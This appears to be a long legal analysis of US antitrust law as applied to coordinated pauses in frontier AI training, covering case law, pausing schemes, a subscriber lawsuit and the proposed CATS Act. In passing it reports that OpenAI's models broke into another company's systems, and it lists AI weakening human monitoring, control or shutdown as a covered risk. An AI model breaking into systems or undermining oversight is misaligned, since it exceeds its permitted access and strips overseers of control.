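If the leading American developers signed an agreement to stop training better models, they would probably violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act, but a developer that stopped on its own would not. Most of the arrangements under discussion fall between these two cases, and no court has ruled on any of them. A plaintiff would have to prove that the developers agreed and that their agreement unreasonably restrained competition. The developers' obvious defense, that they acted for safety, is weaker in antitrust law than most people expect.

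### What counts as an agreement

Section 1 doesn't apply to a company that acts alone, even if its rivals do the same thing. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers accused regional telephone companies of agreeing to stay out of one another's territories. The companies had all stayed out, but each might have had its own reasons. The Supreme Court held that parallel behavior alone was not enough for the lawsuit to proceed, and that a plaintiff must also allege facts that make an agreement plausible.

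One such fact is behavior that would hurt a company acting alone. AI companies keep saying that slowing down would hurt a developer too much unless the others slowed down too. If they all slowed down at once, a plaintiff could quote those statements as evidence that each had assurances from the rest. A stronger argument for needing an exemption would therefore also make it easier to infer an agreement if the companies slowed down without an exemption.

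Competitors can also form an agreement without meeting. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the manager of a cinema chain sent eight film distributors a letter addressed to all of them. He asked them to make rival cinemas charge a minimum ticket price, and they largely did. The Supreme Court found a conspiracy without proof that the distributors had discussed the letter, because each went along with the proposal knowing that the others had received it. A public essay urging an industry to slow down together resembles that letter. But the distributors changed their contracts after receiving it, and a plaintiff suing AI developers would want similar evidence that the developers had changed their plans.

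In its charter, OpenAI committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. Felstead, an AI policy fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, argues that OpenAI could keep only part of this promise on its own. It could stop competing, but it could hardly assist a rival that hadn't consented, so keeping the whole promise would require an agreement to compete less. The charter is so vague about what would trigger the promise that this may never happen.

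### Whether a slowdown restricts output

Felstead argues that a court could treat a coordinated pause as an output restriction, meaning an agreement between competitors to limit what they make, develop or supply. Courts ordinarily hold such agreements illegal per se, without considering any justification. A joint decision to hold back a finished model fits the description well, because it denies customers a product they want.

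A joint limit on training differs from an ordinary cartel, in which companies sell fewer units to raise the price. During a pause in training, developers could still sell as much access to their existing models as anyone wanted. Customers would lose only the better models they would otherwise have had, though that loss counts because antitrust law protects innovation. But judges have little experience with agreements about the pace of research, and the closest precedent, the Justice Department's 1969 case against carmakers over delayed pollution controls, ended in a settlement.

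Courts sometimes decline to apply the per se rule to an agreement that seems to qualify for it. Felstead's longer paper gives two grounds for this: judges lack experience with the type of arrangement, or the product couldn't exist unless competitors cooperated. Both come from *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), a case about limits colleges had placed on televised football. The Supreme Court applied the rule of reason because a sports league can't exist without rules its teams agree on. AI developers will struggle to use that argument, since they can build models without agreeing on anything.

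The argument from inexperience has weaker support than Felstead suggests. The Court said in the *NCAA* case that its decision did not rest on inexperience. Other rulings do support the argument, but in *Arizona v. Maricopa County Medical Society* (1982) the Court applied the per se rule to doctors who had agreed on maximum fees. It rejected the claim that judges knew too little about health care to do so. A judge could similarly reason that agreements to hold back products are familiar to courts, even though AI is new.

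The developers would do better to make the pause a small part of a productive joint project. Courts generally apply the rule of reason to a restriction that such a project reasonably needs, called an ancillary restraint. Felstead cites *Polk Bros. v. Forest City Enterprises* (1985), in which two retailers built a shared building and agreed not to sell each other's main products there. By analogy, developers might set up a joint testing laboratory and agree not to release a model during the few weeks the laboratory needed to examine it. An open-ended halt to training would be much harder to describe as ancillary.

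Escaping the per se rule isn't the same as winning. The colleges got the rule of reason, and they still lost.

### Safety as a defense

Under the rule of reason, the developers could at least try to justify their agreement, but *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) limits the justifications they could offer. The society's code of ethics forbade its members to bid against one another on price, so a client had to choose an engineer before discussing the fee. When the government sued, the society argued that price competition would push engineers into cheap work that endangered the public.

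The Supreme Court called this defense "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". A defendant may argue that its agreement makes a market more competitive, for example by giving customers better information, but not that competition is bad for its industry, because Congress decided otherwise when it passed the act. The Court added that an exception for dangerous goods and services would practically repeal the statute.

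This is a serious problem for a coordinated slowdown. The companies mainly argue that competition makes them build dangerous systems too quickly, and the engineers made the same kind of argument and lost.

Felstead thinks a court might see frontier AI differently, since the potential harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought anything from the developers. The second reason is weak, because a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer, and the society had relied on that kind of danger. The size of a possible AI disaster is a real difference, but the Court objected to judges deciding which industries are too dangerous for competition, and that objection would apply however great the danger was.

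The ruling has limits. The engineers' ban covered simple and complicated projects alike, whether or not a low bid posed any danger. The Court left the society free to ask the trial judge to permit a narrower guideline against deceptively low bids, and it accepted that professional rules can promote competition. Under this reasoning, a common test that let customers compare the safety of two models would have a good chance of being legal, because it would help customers choose.

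Developers could try to defend a pause in similar terms. They might say that a serious accident would destroy public trust in AI, so a short delay now would lead to more sales and better products later. That is at least a claim about the market, but judges may still be suspicious of it. In *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), dentists had jointly refused to send X-rays to insurers, saying that insurers would misread them and deny patients needed care. The Supreme Court rejected this defense because the dentists were assuming that customers would make bad choices if the market gave them what they asked for.

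### Four versions of a pause

The most developed proposal for a coordinated slowdown is *Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 paper by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under their scheme, a pause begins when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. If a test showed that one company's new model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, for example, the company would stop training and deploying that model and others like it, and would hold back related research papers. Other developers would hear of the failure and do the same with their own similar models. Work would resume once the developers had added protections and met set safety thresholds.

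Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to arrange this. The table ranks them by legal exposure, from lowest to highest, largely following Felstead.

| Version | What the developers promise | Is there an agreement between rivals? | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause required by law | Nothing; they obey the law | No | Lawful |
| Voluntary pauses | Nothing; each decides under public pressure | No, unless they have assured one another in some other way | Lawful |
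| Separate contracts with one auditor | Each promises the auditor to pause if its own model or a rival's fails | Probably | Uncertain, with an arguable case for the rule of reason |
| Formal pact | Each promises the others to pause | Yes | Serious risk of per se illegality |

Even the voluntary version has a risk, because it requires developers to learn of one another's failures. A company that hears about a rival's failed test also learns that the rival's next model will be late, so it has less need to hurry with its own. An announcement that describes the danger but leaves out release dates would avoid most of this problem.

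Felstead considers the auditor version more defensible than the formal pact because an independent auditor applying objective tests gives the companies little room to use a safety rule to divide up the market. He also suggests that the auditor might qualify as a standard-setting body, in which case an existing federal statute would guarantee it review under the rule of reason.

Splitting one pact into several contracts doesn't reduce the legal risk much by itself, though. A developer has little reason to promise to stop when a rival's model fails unless the rival promises the same. In *Toys "R" Us v. FTC* (2000), the retailer persuaded toy makers one by one to limit what they sold to warehouse clubs, and the toy makers agreed on condition that their competitors did too. An appeals court upheld the FTC's finding that the toy makers had in effect agreed with one another. A court could well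 reach the same conclusion about the auditor's contracts. The formal pact that Alaga and Schuett describe also uses a third party to run the tests, so it has much of the same advantage as the auditor version. The legal risk of the auditor version is therefore probably closer to that of a formal pact than that of voluntary pauses.

Each developer could instead promise the auditor to pause only when its own model failed. That would remove Felstead's main worry, that one company's failure would hold back another's products. But it would also leave rivals free to keep racing, which Alaga and Schuett wanted to prevent.

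### Verification and penalties

Penalties show most clearly the conflict Felstead identifies between making a pause work and keeping it lawful. In the first version of the race game described earlier, a company gained 20 by racing while its rival held back, so any penalty above 20 that was sure to be imposed would have kept both companies to the deal. But a contract requiring a company to pay its competitor such a penalty would also be a plaintiff's best evidence that the two had an agreement.

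The conflict is sharpest for informal arrangements. If executives share an understanding and put nothing in writing, their best defense is that they never agreed. But the inspections and notices to rivals that would let the companies rely on the arrangement would also be evidence of an agreement.

If the developers sign a public pact, the existence of an agreement is no longer in dispute, so verification adds much less legal risk. Verification might even help them under the rule of reason, because good records could show that a pause covered only the dangerous models and ended when the danger did. An outside inspector could also keep the companies' training plans secret from one another by reporting only whether each had complied. But verification would not protect a pact that a court considered illegal per se.

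Penalties are legally riskier than inspections because penalties themselves restrain competition. A company that can leave a pause whenever it likes is still partly free to compete, but it would lose that freedom if it had to pay its rivals a billion dollars for leaving.

### Lobbying for a law together

Antitrust law allows competitors to lobby together for a law, even one that would hurt competition. Lawyers call this protection the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, after two Supreme Court cases. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), railroads had run a publicity campaign for laws that would burden the trucking industry. The Court held that the Sherman Act doesn't apply to joint efforts to get a law passed or enforced, whatever the motive. In *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965), it extended the protection to efforts to lobby executive officials. The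 doctrine doesn't protect shams, in which companies use a government process to harass a competitor and don't care about the result.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could therefore jointly ask Congress for a statute limiting the training of new models, or for an antitrust exemption. If Congress passed the limit, they could all obey it.

The companies couldn't adopt the limit among themselves while they waited for a law. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers who represented poor defendants in Washington, D.C., had refused new cases until the city passed a law raising their pay. The Supreme Court found their boycott illegal even though the city had passed the law, because the lawyers had restrained trade themselves to get it. The FTC's case against the Puerto Rican lubricant importers rested on the same distinction between asking for a law and restraining trade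 themselves.

The doctrine also gives only limited protection to companies that set industry standards. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit had packed a private association's meeting with people who would vote to keep plastic conduit out of its model code. Although many states routinely adopted that code as law, the Court refused to treat the vote as lobbying. AI companies that write a private safety standard can't count on protection just because they hope a legislature will adopt it later.

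Under *Pennington*, a judge may also let a jury hear about lobbying as evidence of what the companies intended. OpenAI can't be liable for asking Congress whether a slowdown is legal, but a plaintiff might still use the question to explain what OpenAI did next.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

On September 18, subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. The case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, is before a federal court in Northern California and tests how much public statements can prove. According to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*, the plaintiffs are from Florida and California.

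They accept that any of the companies may slow down on its own for safety reasons. Huamani reported that they object to companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". They also don't object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption, so their legal theory is consistent with the distinction made in the lobbying cases.

As evidence of an agreement, the plaintiffs first cite Amodei's September 12 essay and the favorable replies from the other companies' leaders. They also cite the employees' July petition, whose signers acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". That phrase helps the plaintiffs because it suggests that no company would slow down without assurances from the others. But the signers were asking for government action, which they could lawfully do together.

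The exchange is ambiguous. An executive who agrees that the industry should slow down has endorsed an opinion but may not have promised anything. Amodei also wrote that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Asking for permission to hold talks suggests that there was no agreement yet. Altman's reply is more useful to the plaintiffs. He wrote that OpenAI need not wait for an exemption "to begin the work of providing this confidence", which could mean work by OpenAI alone or with its rivals.

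Private communication between the companies would matter more than any of these posts. According to an analysis that ChatGPT wrote and Hetzscholdt (2026) published in a newsletter, the complaint alleges that competitors met and that a working group has been active since July. An AI-written summary is poor evidence of what a complaint contains, but Lehane had already confirmed that OpenAI was working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety. He did not name SpaceXAI, so the case against it looks weakest. For the other three, the outcome may depend on whether they discussed test methods or release schedules.

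Airline passengers have brought similar cases with mixed results. One suit accused the four largest US airlines of agreeing to limit the growth in seats, based partly on executives' public praise for "capacity discipline". A federal judge refused to dismiss the case in 2016, and two of the airlines later settled. In another, passengers cited what Delta and AirTran executives had told investors about baggage fees. The court also let that suit proceed at first, but the airlines won after it looked at the evidence. Public statements can evidently be enough to get a plaintiff access to internal emails, which is a large part of what AI companies' lawyers fear.

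The harm is harder to prove than the agreement. The subscribers sued six days after the alleged agreement, which left almost no time for development to slow down. To win damages for the lost value of their subscriptions, they would have to estimate how good the models would have been without the agreement and how much the difference was worth to a monthly subscriber. An order to stop the conduct would be easier to get, since the Clayton Act allows one when a plaintiff shows a threat of harm.

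None of the companies had responded to Huamani's request for comment by the day after the filing. By early December the press had reported neither a formal answer from them nor a ruling. They will probably argue that they never agreed to anything, that their statements were part of a public debate about regulation, and that nobody has lost money. Some may also try to move the claims into private arbitration. Microsoft tried this when ChatGPT users sued it for allegedly forcing OpenAI to use only its cloud computing. Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reports that a federal judge in California refused to send those claims to arbitration but dismissed the antitrust claim. That case concerned very different conduct, so it is little guide to this one.

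The subscribers' case looks weak based on the public statements alone. If the companies win because nobody can show a loss, the court may never rule on whether a real slowdown would be legal.

The FTC can act against an invitation to collude even if nobody accepts it. In 2006 it settled such a case with Valassis, a publisher of newspaper inserts whose chief executive had used a call with stock analysts to describe terms for ending a price war. A proposal to slow down for safety, made partly to the government, is much easier to defend than one about prices. But it could still give the FTC a case that the subscribers don't have, because private parties can't sue under the FTC Act.

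### Cooperation that is probably legal already

Some lawyers think the companies mostly don't need the permission they are asking for. Miller, of the law firm Vinson & Elkins, writes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that frontier developers have more room for collective safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests. Miller says that several existing options offer different degrees of protection and oversight, including a letter in which the Justice Department says whether it intends to challenge a planned arrangement.

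This view is persuasive for narrow cooperation. Developers that exchange descriptions of a newly discovered attack, or agree on a way to test whether a model can help build a weapon, aren't limiting what anyone sells. Each can still release whatever it likes, whenever it likes. Such work should be judged under the rule of reason, and its benefits are easy to state in terms of competition, since developers avoid duplicated research and customers get safer products. The engineers' case doesn't prevent this defense, because nobody has to argue that competition is harmful.

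Cooperation becomes legally riskier, however, if the largest companies design a shared test so that only they can afford to pass it, or if engineers exchanging information about security flaws start comparing launch dates. Companies can manage both risks without an act of Congress by opening the testing standard to outsiders and keeping commercial staff out of the security discussions.

Felstead worries more than Miller about the chilling effect of possible lawsuits, but he doesn't want a general exemption either. He favors a narrow mechanism for safety coordination, with conditions to stop companies from using it as cover for collusion. Under current law, the strongest case for any new permission is for joint commitments to delay training or release. Amodei's waiver for safety conversations would mostly cover talks that companies can probably already hold, as long as they don't discuss their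 schedules.

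## The proposed exemption, clause by clause

The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, or CATS Act, would let companies exchange information about certain AI dangers and agree to delay or limit AI because of them. Senators Adam Schiff (D-California) and Jim Banks (R-Indiana) introduced it on July 23, 2026, and Representatives Bob Latta (R-Ohio) and George Whitesides (D-California) introduced it in the House the same day. The bill was not a response to OpenAI's question to Congress, which became public seven weeks later, but it would make some coordinated slowdowns legal.

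The bill covers much more than Chinese copying of American models, although its sponsors presented it as a defense against that. Their one-page summary, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, 2026), cites Anthropic's discovery that Chinese laboratories had used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models.

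### The six covered risks

The exemption applies only to "covered" security risks. A covered risk is the potential for AI to do one of six things:

1. Be stolen, distilled, turned into a weapon, trained or deployed by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, or by an organization one of them controls, in a way that seriously threatens national security.
2. Substantially help someone make or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
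3. Disrupt critical infrastructure, such as the power grid, badly enough to affect security or public health and safety.
4. Substantially weaken the ability of the people responsible for it to monitor it, control it or shut it down.
5. Improve itself or other AI autonomously, in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the dangers above.
6. Be open to unauthorized access that creates a substantial risk of any of the dangers above, or that benefits one of the four governments.

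The list leaves out job losses, fraud, harm to children who use chatbots, and the general worry that AI is advancing too fast. Companies that wanted to slow automated AI research would have to connect it to a weapon, a loss of control or another listed danger. That shouldn't be difficult, because the fifth risk closely matches the recursive self-improvement that Anthropic warned about in June.

The list is broad within these subjects. A model needs only the "potential" to cause harm, and the bill does not define an offensive cyber weapon. OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems in July, so a developer could probably find a covered risk in almost any frontier model. The list therefore does little to limit which models the companies could agree to delay, and the limits have to come from the other clauses.

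### Sharing information and agreeing to delay

Section 3(a)(1), the sharing clause, protects companies that exchange information or assistance about a covered risk. Assistance includes software, hardware, data and staff. For example, a developer could tell a rival which accounts had been copying its model, or lend the rival engineers to help block those accounts. Both companies would still be free to sell whatever they liked.

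Section 3(a)(2), the delay clause, protects agreements to delay or otherwise limit the release, deployment, use, development, training, testing or evaluation of AI. This is the coordinated slowdown that OpenAI asked about. The clause sets no maximum length, so a pause could last ten years.

Just Security suggested two uses for the delay clause besides a general slowdown. American developers could agree to release new models only to trusted partners at first, so that Chinese laboratories would have to wait longer to copy them. A developer can't achieve this alone if a rival is selling a comparable model to everyone. Developers could also agree to give the government more than the 30 days of pre-release access that a 2026 executive order requested. Each might hesitate to offer the extra time alone, for fear of launching after its rivals.

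The bill applies to any "non-Federal entity", a term from an earlier cybersecurity law that includes private companies of every kind. Cloud-computing companies and chipmakers could therefore join an agreement, as well as AI developers.

The exemption also extends to state antitrust laws, but the drafting is clumsy. The definition includes state laws only so far as they are consistent with federal antitrust law, which the bill says they are "to the extent they do not conflict". A state attorney general could argue that a stricter state law conflicts with federal law, so it falls outside the definition and still applies. A court might reject that argument because it would defeat the purpose of including state laws, but a cautious lawyer would still see a risk.

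### The conditions

Both clauses require an "exclusive purpose", but the bill lets companies have other purposes for "not more than an insubstantial part" of what they do. The Supreme Court interpreted a similar requirement in tax law in *Better Business Bureau v. United States* (1945), where an organization that taught the public about fraud sought a tax exemption reserved for groups with exclusively educational or similar purposes. The Court denied the exemption because the organization also aimed to promote profitable business, and one substantial purpose outside the permitted ones was enough to disqualify it. If a court read the CATS Act the same way, a significant commercial aim would defeat the companies' defense even if the danger was real.

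Companies must also act in good faith. A company that receives information or help may use it only for security purposes, and it needs reasonable internal controls to limit other uses. For example, it might keep a rival's test results away from its sales staff.

The exemption is an affirmative defense, so the burden of proving it is on the companies. A plaintiff would first have to make an ordinary antitrust case. A company would then have to prove that it more likely than not acted in good faith and for the exclusive purpose. This is sensible, since the companies have the evidence about their own motives. But it means the exemption would not stop people from suing. A judge can rarely decide a question of purpose from the complaint alone, so a company might have to hand over its emails before it won.

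The delay clause also requires the companies to send the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division a written notice before a delay begins. The notice must describe the specific risk and the scope of the restriction.

The companies have to notify the department, but they don't need its approval or have to wait for a reply, and it doesn't have to send one. They could send the notice in the morning and stop training that afternoon, whereas companies planning a large merger must notify the government and then usually wait 30 days. A waiting period could be dangerous in an emergency, but without one, nobody outside the agreement has to check the claimed danger before training stops. The department's silence wouldn't protect the companies from a customer's lawsuit.

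The notices would be secret. The department could use them only to seek an injunction, a court order to stop the conduct, and would have no discretion to make them public. Some secrecy is justified because a notice might describe how to misuse a model. But customers and smaller developers might never learn that a delay was a joint decision, which would leave them unable to challenge it. It is also unclear how secrecy would work in a private lawsuit, where a company relying on the delay clause would presumably have to show that it gave notice. Congress could solve much of this by requiring a short public summary without the technical details.

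The Attorney General could seek an injunction against joint action that violates antitrust law. The exemption would not prevent an injunction if the companies failed to prove their purpose, or if the government showed that their action was likely to increase the covered risks overall. For example, a pause might increase those risks if it let a Chinese developer take the lead. In that case the court could end the pause, but the exemption would still protect the companies from paying damages for it.

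The Attorney General could not stop a sincere delay just because it harmed customers too much. Suppose two developers halted training for two years over a modest danger, honestly believing this was necessary. A court applying the rule of reason would weigh the harm to competition, but under the CATS Act it would consider the length of the pause only as a possible reason to doubt the companies' purpose.

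### The ban on price fixing and what it leaves out

The sponsors emphasize that the bill would not legalize ordinary collusion. Their one-page summary lists price fixing, market allocation, boycotts and monopolization under the heading "What Stays Illegal". *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, 2026) states that the bill "explicitly prohibits" these practices.

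That is accurate only for the sharing clause. The relevant rule begins "Subsection (a)(1) shall not be construed to permit price-fixing" and does not mention subsection (a)(2), the delay clause. The rule also covers exchanges of price or cost information, but only under the sharing clause.

The drafters may have done this because a joint delay restricts output, and courts treat agreements to restrict output much like price fixing. If the rule applied to both clauses, a plaintiff could argue that it forbade the delays the bill was meant to allow. This would explain why the drafters were careful about boycotts and market allocation, but not why they left out prices, since developers can agree on a release date without discussing what they charge.

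The omission doesn't make price fixing legal. The delay clause protects only agreements that work by delaying or limiting AI, and a promise to keep prices high normally does neither. The companies would also have to prove that they acted exclusively for the purpose the exemption allows, and customers could still sue over any violation that isn't exempt. But "otherwise limiting" the deployment or use of AI is a loose phrase. If one developer agreed to stay out of biology and another agreed to stay out of cybersecurity, they would be dividing up a market, but they would also be limiting deployment in the literal sense. Whether their agreement was legal would depend almost entirely on its purpose.

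Just Security concluded that the bill's safeguards make abuse "highly unlikely". That seems right for the sharing clause, which combines the exclusive-purpose test with an express ban on the usual kinds of collusion. The conclusion is too strong for the delay clause, which has no such ban and allows a much more serious restriction on competition. Congress could fix this by applying the ban to both clauses and adding that a properly notified delay does not violate it.

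The sponsors also say little about delays when describing the bill. Banks's release mentions "defensive measures" and responses when people lose control of AI, but not delaying a model. The Office of Sen. Adam Schiff's *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026) mentions "delaying or limiting the deployment of high-risk AI models", but the bill also covers development and training and is not limited to high-risk models.

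### A 60-day delay

Three hypothetical developers, A, B and C, test their next models and find that each model can break into the control systems of water utilities. They agree not to release the models for 60 days, while software makers fix the flaws.

The developers could compare their test results under the sharing clause. Before starting the delay, they would have to notify the Antitrust Division of the danger, the models they were holding back and the 60-day period. If a customer later sued, they would have to prove that they had acted in good faith to reduce the risk. They would have a strong defense if they could produce the test reports, a list of the flaws and a repair schedule that matched the delay's end date. The Attorney General might still try to end the delay, perhaps by showing that utilities needed the new models to find the flaws in time.

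**A mixed motive.** Suppose that B's model is behind schedule, so B benefits from the delay. That alone shouldn't matter, because B can benefit from an agreement without having made it for that reason. But if the engineers thought 20 days was enough and B insisted on 60 to get more holiday sales from its old model, two-thirds of the delay would have a commercial purpose, and B would probably lose its defense.

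A and C's position would be less clear. The burden-of-proof clause refers to "the entity's actions", which suggests that a court would judge each company separately. But the delay clause protects companies that agree for the exclusive purpose of reducing risk, and a plaintiff could argue that B's motive disqualified the whole agreement. That would be a serious risk for A and C, because an antitrust conspirator can be liable for all the damages, not only its own share.

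Suppose the three developers also want a smaller one, D, to hold back its model. They could invite D to join, and D could refuse. But if they threatened to have D's cloud provider cut off its computing power, they would be organizing a boycott. The bill expressly excludes boycotts from the sharing clause, but not from its other clauses.

The three might argue that the delay clause protects them, because it covers limits on the training of "artificial intelligence" without specifying whose. This argument should fail if D's model has no dangerous cyber skills, since stopping it would not reduce the risk. If D's model is just as dangerous as theirs, the argument is much stronger. The bill might then let three large companies force a competitor to stop, as long as they described the restriction in their notice and could prove their purpose. If D gave in and wanted to use the exemption itself,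 it would have to prove that it joined to reduce the risk, when it had joined out of fear.

**A side deal on prices.** The three might also agree not to discount their existing models during the delay. The exemption would not cover that agreement, so the companies and their executives could face criminal charges. Plaintiffs could use the side deal as evidence that the delay itself was motivated by profit.

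A minimum price for cybersecurity features would be a harder case if the developers said it was meant to keep amateur hackers out, because they could describe it as a limit on "use". A court should be skeptical, because checking customers' identities would probably screen out hackers better than charging everyone more. An express ban on price agreements would avoid the argument.

### The cybersecurity law of 2015

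The CATS Act follows the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that warn one another about hacking. The 2015 act's antitrust clause, in a version of the bill on the Cyber Policy Portal, covers the exchange of a "cyber threat indicator" and help with preventing, investigating or mitigating a threat. A typical indicator is the address of a malicious website, which two banks can exchange without affecting how they compete for customers.

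The 2014 statement by the Justice Department and the FTC had already treated such exchanges as generally good for competition, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), and it stayed in effect after the agencies withdrew their broader collaboration guidelines in 2024. So when Congress created the 2015 exemption, the agencies already considered the conduct it covered mostly lawful. Just Security, which supports the CATS Act, acknowledged that the 2015 law may not have changed the boundaries of antitrust law much, and credited it mainly with making them clearer.

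Schiff's office wrote that the CATS Act "tracks" the 2015 law. The sharing clause does, but it is stricter because companies must prove an exclusive purpose. The delay clause has no equivalent in the 2015 law, which didn't allow banks to agree to postpone their products. The older law also forbids price fixing, market allocation and boycotts under any of its provisions, and it bars companies from exchanging customer lists or plans for future competition. The CATS Act's own ban omits customer lists and plans for future competition. Developers could hardly agree on a delay without revealing their plans, but the ban applies only to the sharing clause, which doesn't require them to discuss a delay.

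There is little evidence that the 2015 law increased sharing. Schiff's office wrote that the law had "successfully enabled" companies and government bodies to exchange threat information for a decade, but gave no figures. Even a rise after 2015 would be hard to interpret, because cyberattacks were also becoming more common and companies had more reason to cooperate. A useful study would compare sharing that the law protected with similar sharing that it didn't. Without such evidence, the law is a good model for writing an exemption but weak support for the claim that an exemption would change what companies do.

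Congress gave the 2015 law an expiry date, which forced lawmakers to reconsider the exemption. In August 2026, *AI Briefing*, a newsletter from the law firm Faegre Drinker, described the law's future as unresolved. The CATS Act has no expiry date, although the case for one is stronger than it was for the 2015 law because nobody has tried an exemption for joint delays in AI.

### The attempt to use the defense bill

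The sponsors first tried to pass the exemption as part of the annual defense policy bill. Congress passes this bill almost every year, so lawmakers often attach measures to it that might fail on their own. Supporters of overriding state AI laws had tried the same approach in 2025.

Latta offered his version in June 2026, in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). Schiff and Banks submitted theirs on July 13 as Senate amendment 6561, printed in the Congressional Record's *Senate Resolution 801* (2026). The text changed in important ways before the sponsors introduced the separate bill on July 23.

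| | House amendment, June 18 | Senate amendment 6561, July 13 | CATS Act, July 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the delay clause protects | Exchanging information or assistance to coordinate a delay | Exchanging information or assistance to coordinate a delay | Coordinating or agreeing on the delay itself |
| Who receives notice | Attorney General and FTC | Attorney General | Head of the Antitrust Division |
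| When self-improving AI is a covered risk | It creates a "reasonable" risk of another listed harm | It creates a "reasonable" risk of another listed harm | It creates a "substantial" risk of another listed harm |

The July 23 bill describes the danger from self-improving AI more narrowly than the earlier versions did, but it gives companies much firmer protection for a slowdown. Under the earlier versions, a plaintiff could have argued that developers could discuss a delay but not carry it out.

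The House amendment also gave the government more power to protect competition. The exemption would not have applied if the Attorney General or the FTC determined that the companies were "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts". The CATS Act has no such provision and gives the FTC no role in reviewing notices. Companies would have had good reason to dislike the earlier rule, because an agency could have removed their protection after they relied on it. But instead of dropping the competition test, Congress could have required a court to make that decision.

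It is unclear who kept the exemption out of the defense bill, or why. Gold reported that senators had "secured" it earlier in the year, but the headline said only that they had "sought to add" it. On July 13 the Senate ordered amendment 6561 to lie on the table, which made it available for debate but did not add it to the bill. The senators may have had a promise that the bill's managers would include it in a package of agreed changes. Such a promise can fall through without a public vote, so there may be no formal record of a removal.

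Bullis (2026), in *House passes $1.14 trillion defense policy bill amid Iran war*, reported on July 22 that the defense bill had also lost Democratic support over its cost and the war. Latta introduced the separate exemption bill the next day, which suggests that his amendment had not made it into the House version. Ioanes (2026), in *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill*, reported that lawmakers were still arguing over the defense bill's contents in November. The exemption could therefore still have been added, but by early December Congress had not enacted it in either bill.

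The Senate bill, S. 5105, went to the Judiciary Committee, according to PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th)* (2026). The House bill has five Republican and four Democratic cosponsors, according to AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026). Both bills will expire in January unless Congress passes the measure first.

### Supporters and opponents

Google is the only frontier developer on the list of endorsers that Schiff's office published in July. OpenAI and Anthropic are not on it, though both later sought relief from antitrust law or clarity about it. They may have preferred a different bill or not yet taken a public position.

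The other endorsers are an unusual mix. They include the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group; the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank; the Center for AI Safety Action Fund; and the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 letter calling for a pause. Banks's office added praise from people at the Heritage Foundation, the American Enterprise Institute and American Compass.

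Most of the supporters quoted by the two offices discussed foreign espionage or sharing information about threats, and none mentioned delaying a model, so they don't necessarily agree about slowing AI down. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group, said companies would "lose the excuse for staying silent". That is a good argument for the sharing clause, though companies could still cite the cost of proving their purpose in court.

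The best-known critics, including FTC chair Andrew Ferguson and the two Republican senators who spoke out in September, were not responding to this bill in particular. The Trump administration wasn't either when it made the "moat-digging" remark reported by Law360. The charge that large developers would use an exemption to protect their position applies mainly to the delay clause, because exchanging warnings about hackers does little to keep competitors out.

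The administration's position also differs between the two activities. According to Just Security, it promised in April to help companies coordinate against distillation, which is the purpose of the sharing clause. Congress could probably pass that clause more easily by itself. But doing so would mostly protect cooperation that is already likely to be legal, and the slowdown OpenAI asked about would remain as risky as before.

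## Ways to permit cooperation without an exemption

AI companies could get some permission to cooperate even if Congress never passes the CATS Act. The ways of getting it differ in speed, certainty, public oversight, and who could still sue the companies afterwards.

### Agency guidelines

Guidelines explaining how the enforcement agencies intend to apply the law would help the most companies the fastest. The Justice Department and the FTC had such guidelines from 2000 to 2024, the Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors. They covered joint ventures, research partnerships, information sharing and some trade association work, according to Foley & Lardner's *FTC and DOJ Withdraw Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors* (2025).

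The guidelines also contained "safety zones" for collaborations that the agencies would not ordinarily challenge. One zone covered companies that together held no more than 20% of each affected market. Another covered joint research if at least three other independent research efforts could compete closely with it. Neither zone covered agreements that are illegal per se.

These zones would have helped frontier developers little. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together almost certainly exceed 20% of any sensibly defined market for frontier models. They could have used the research zone only if three comparable rivals stayed outside their project, but a slowdown works best when every leading developer joins.

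The agencies withdrew the guidelines on December 11, 2024, after a 3–2 vote at the FTC. Bloomberg Law's *FTC, DOJ Withdraw Guidance for Collaboration Among Competitors* (2024) reported that the agencies thought the guidelines ignored newer technologies such as AI and risked "creating safe harbors that have no basis in antitrust statutes". The agencies told businesses to read the statutes and case law instead. The American Action Forum objected that many companies lack the expertise to do so, which is a fair concern for small manufacturers but a weak argument for OpenAI.

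Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, objected to the withdrawal because a new president was about to take office. He agreed that the FTC should revisit its "nonbinding guidance" from time to time, so his dissent is weak evidence of what he would put in a replacement.

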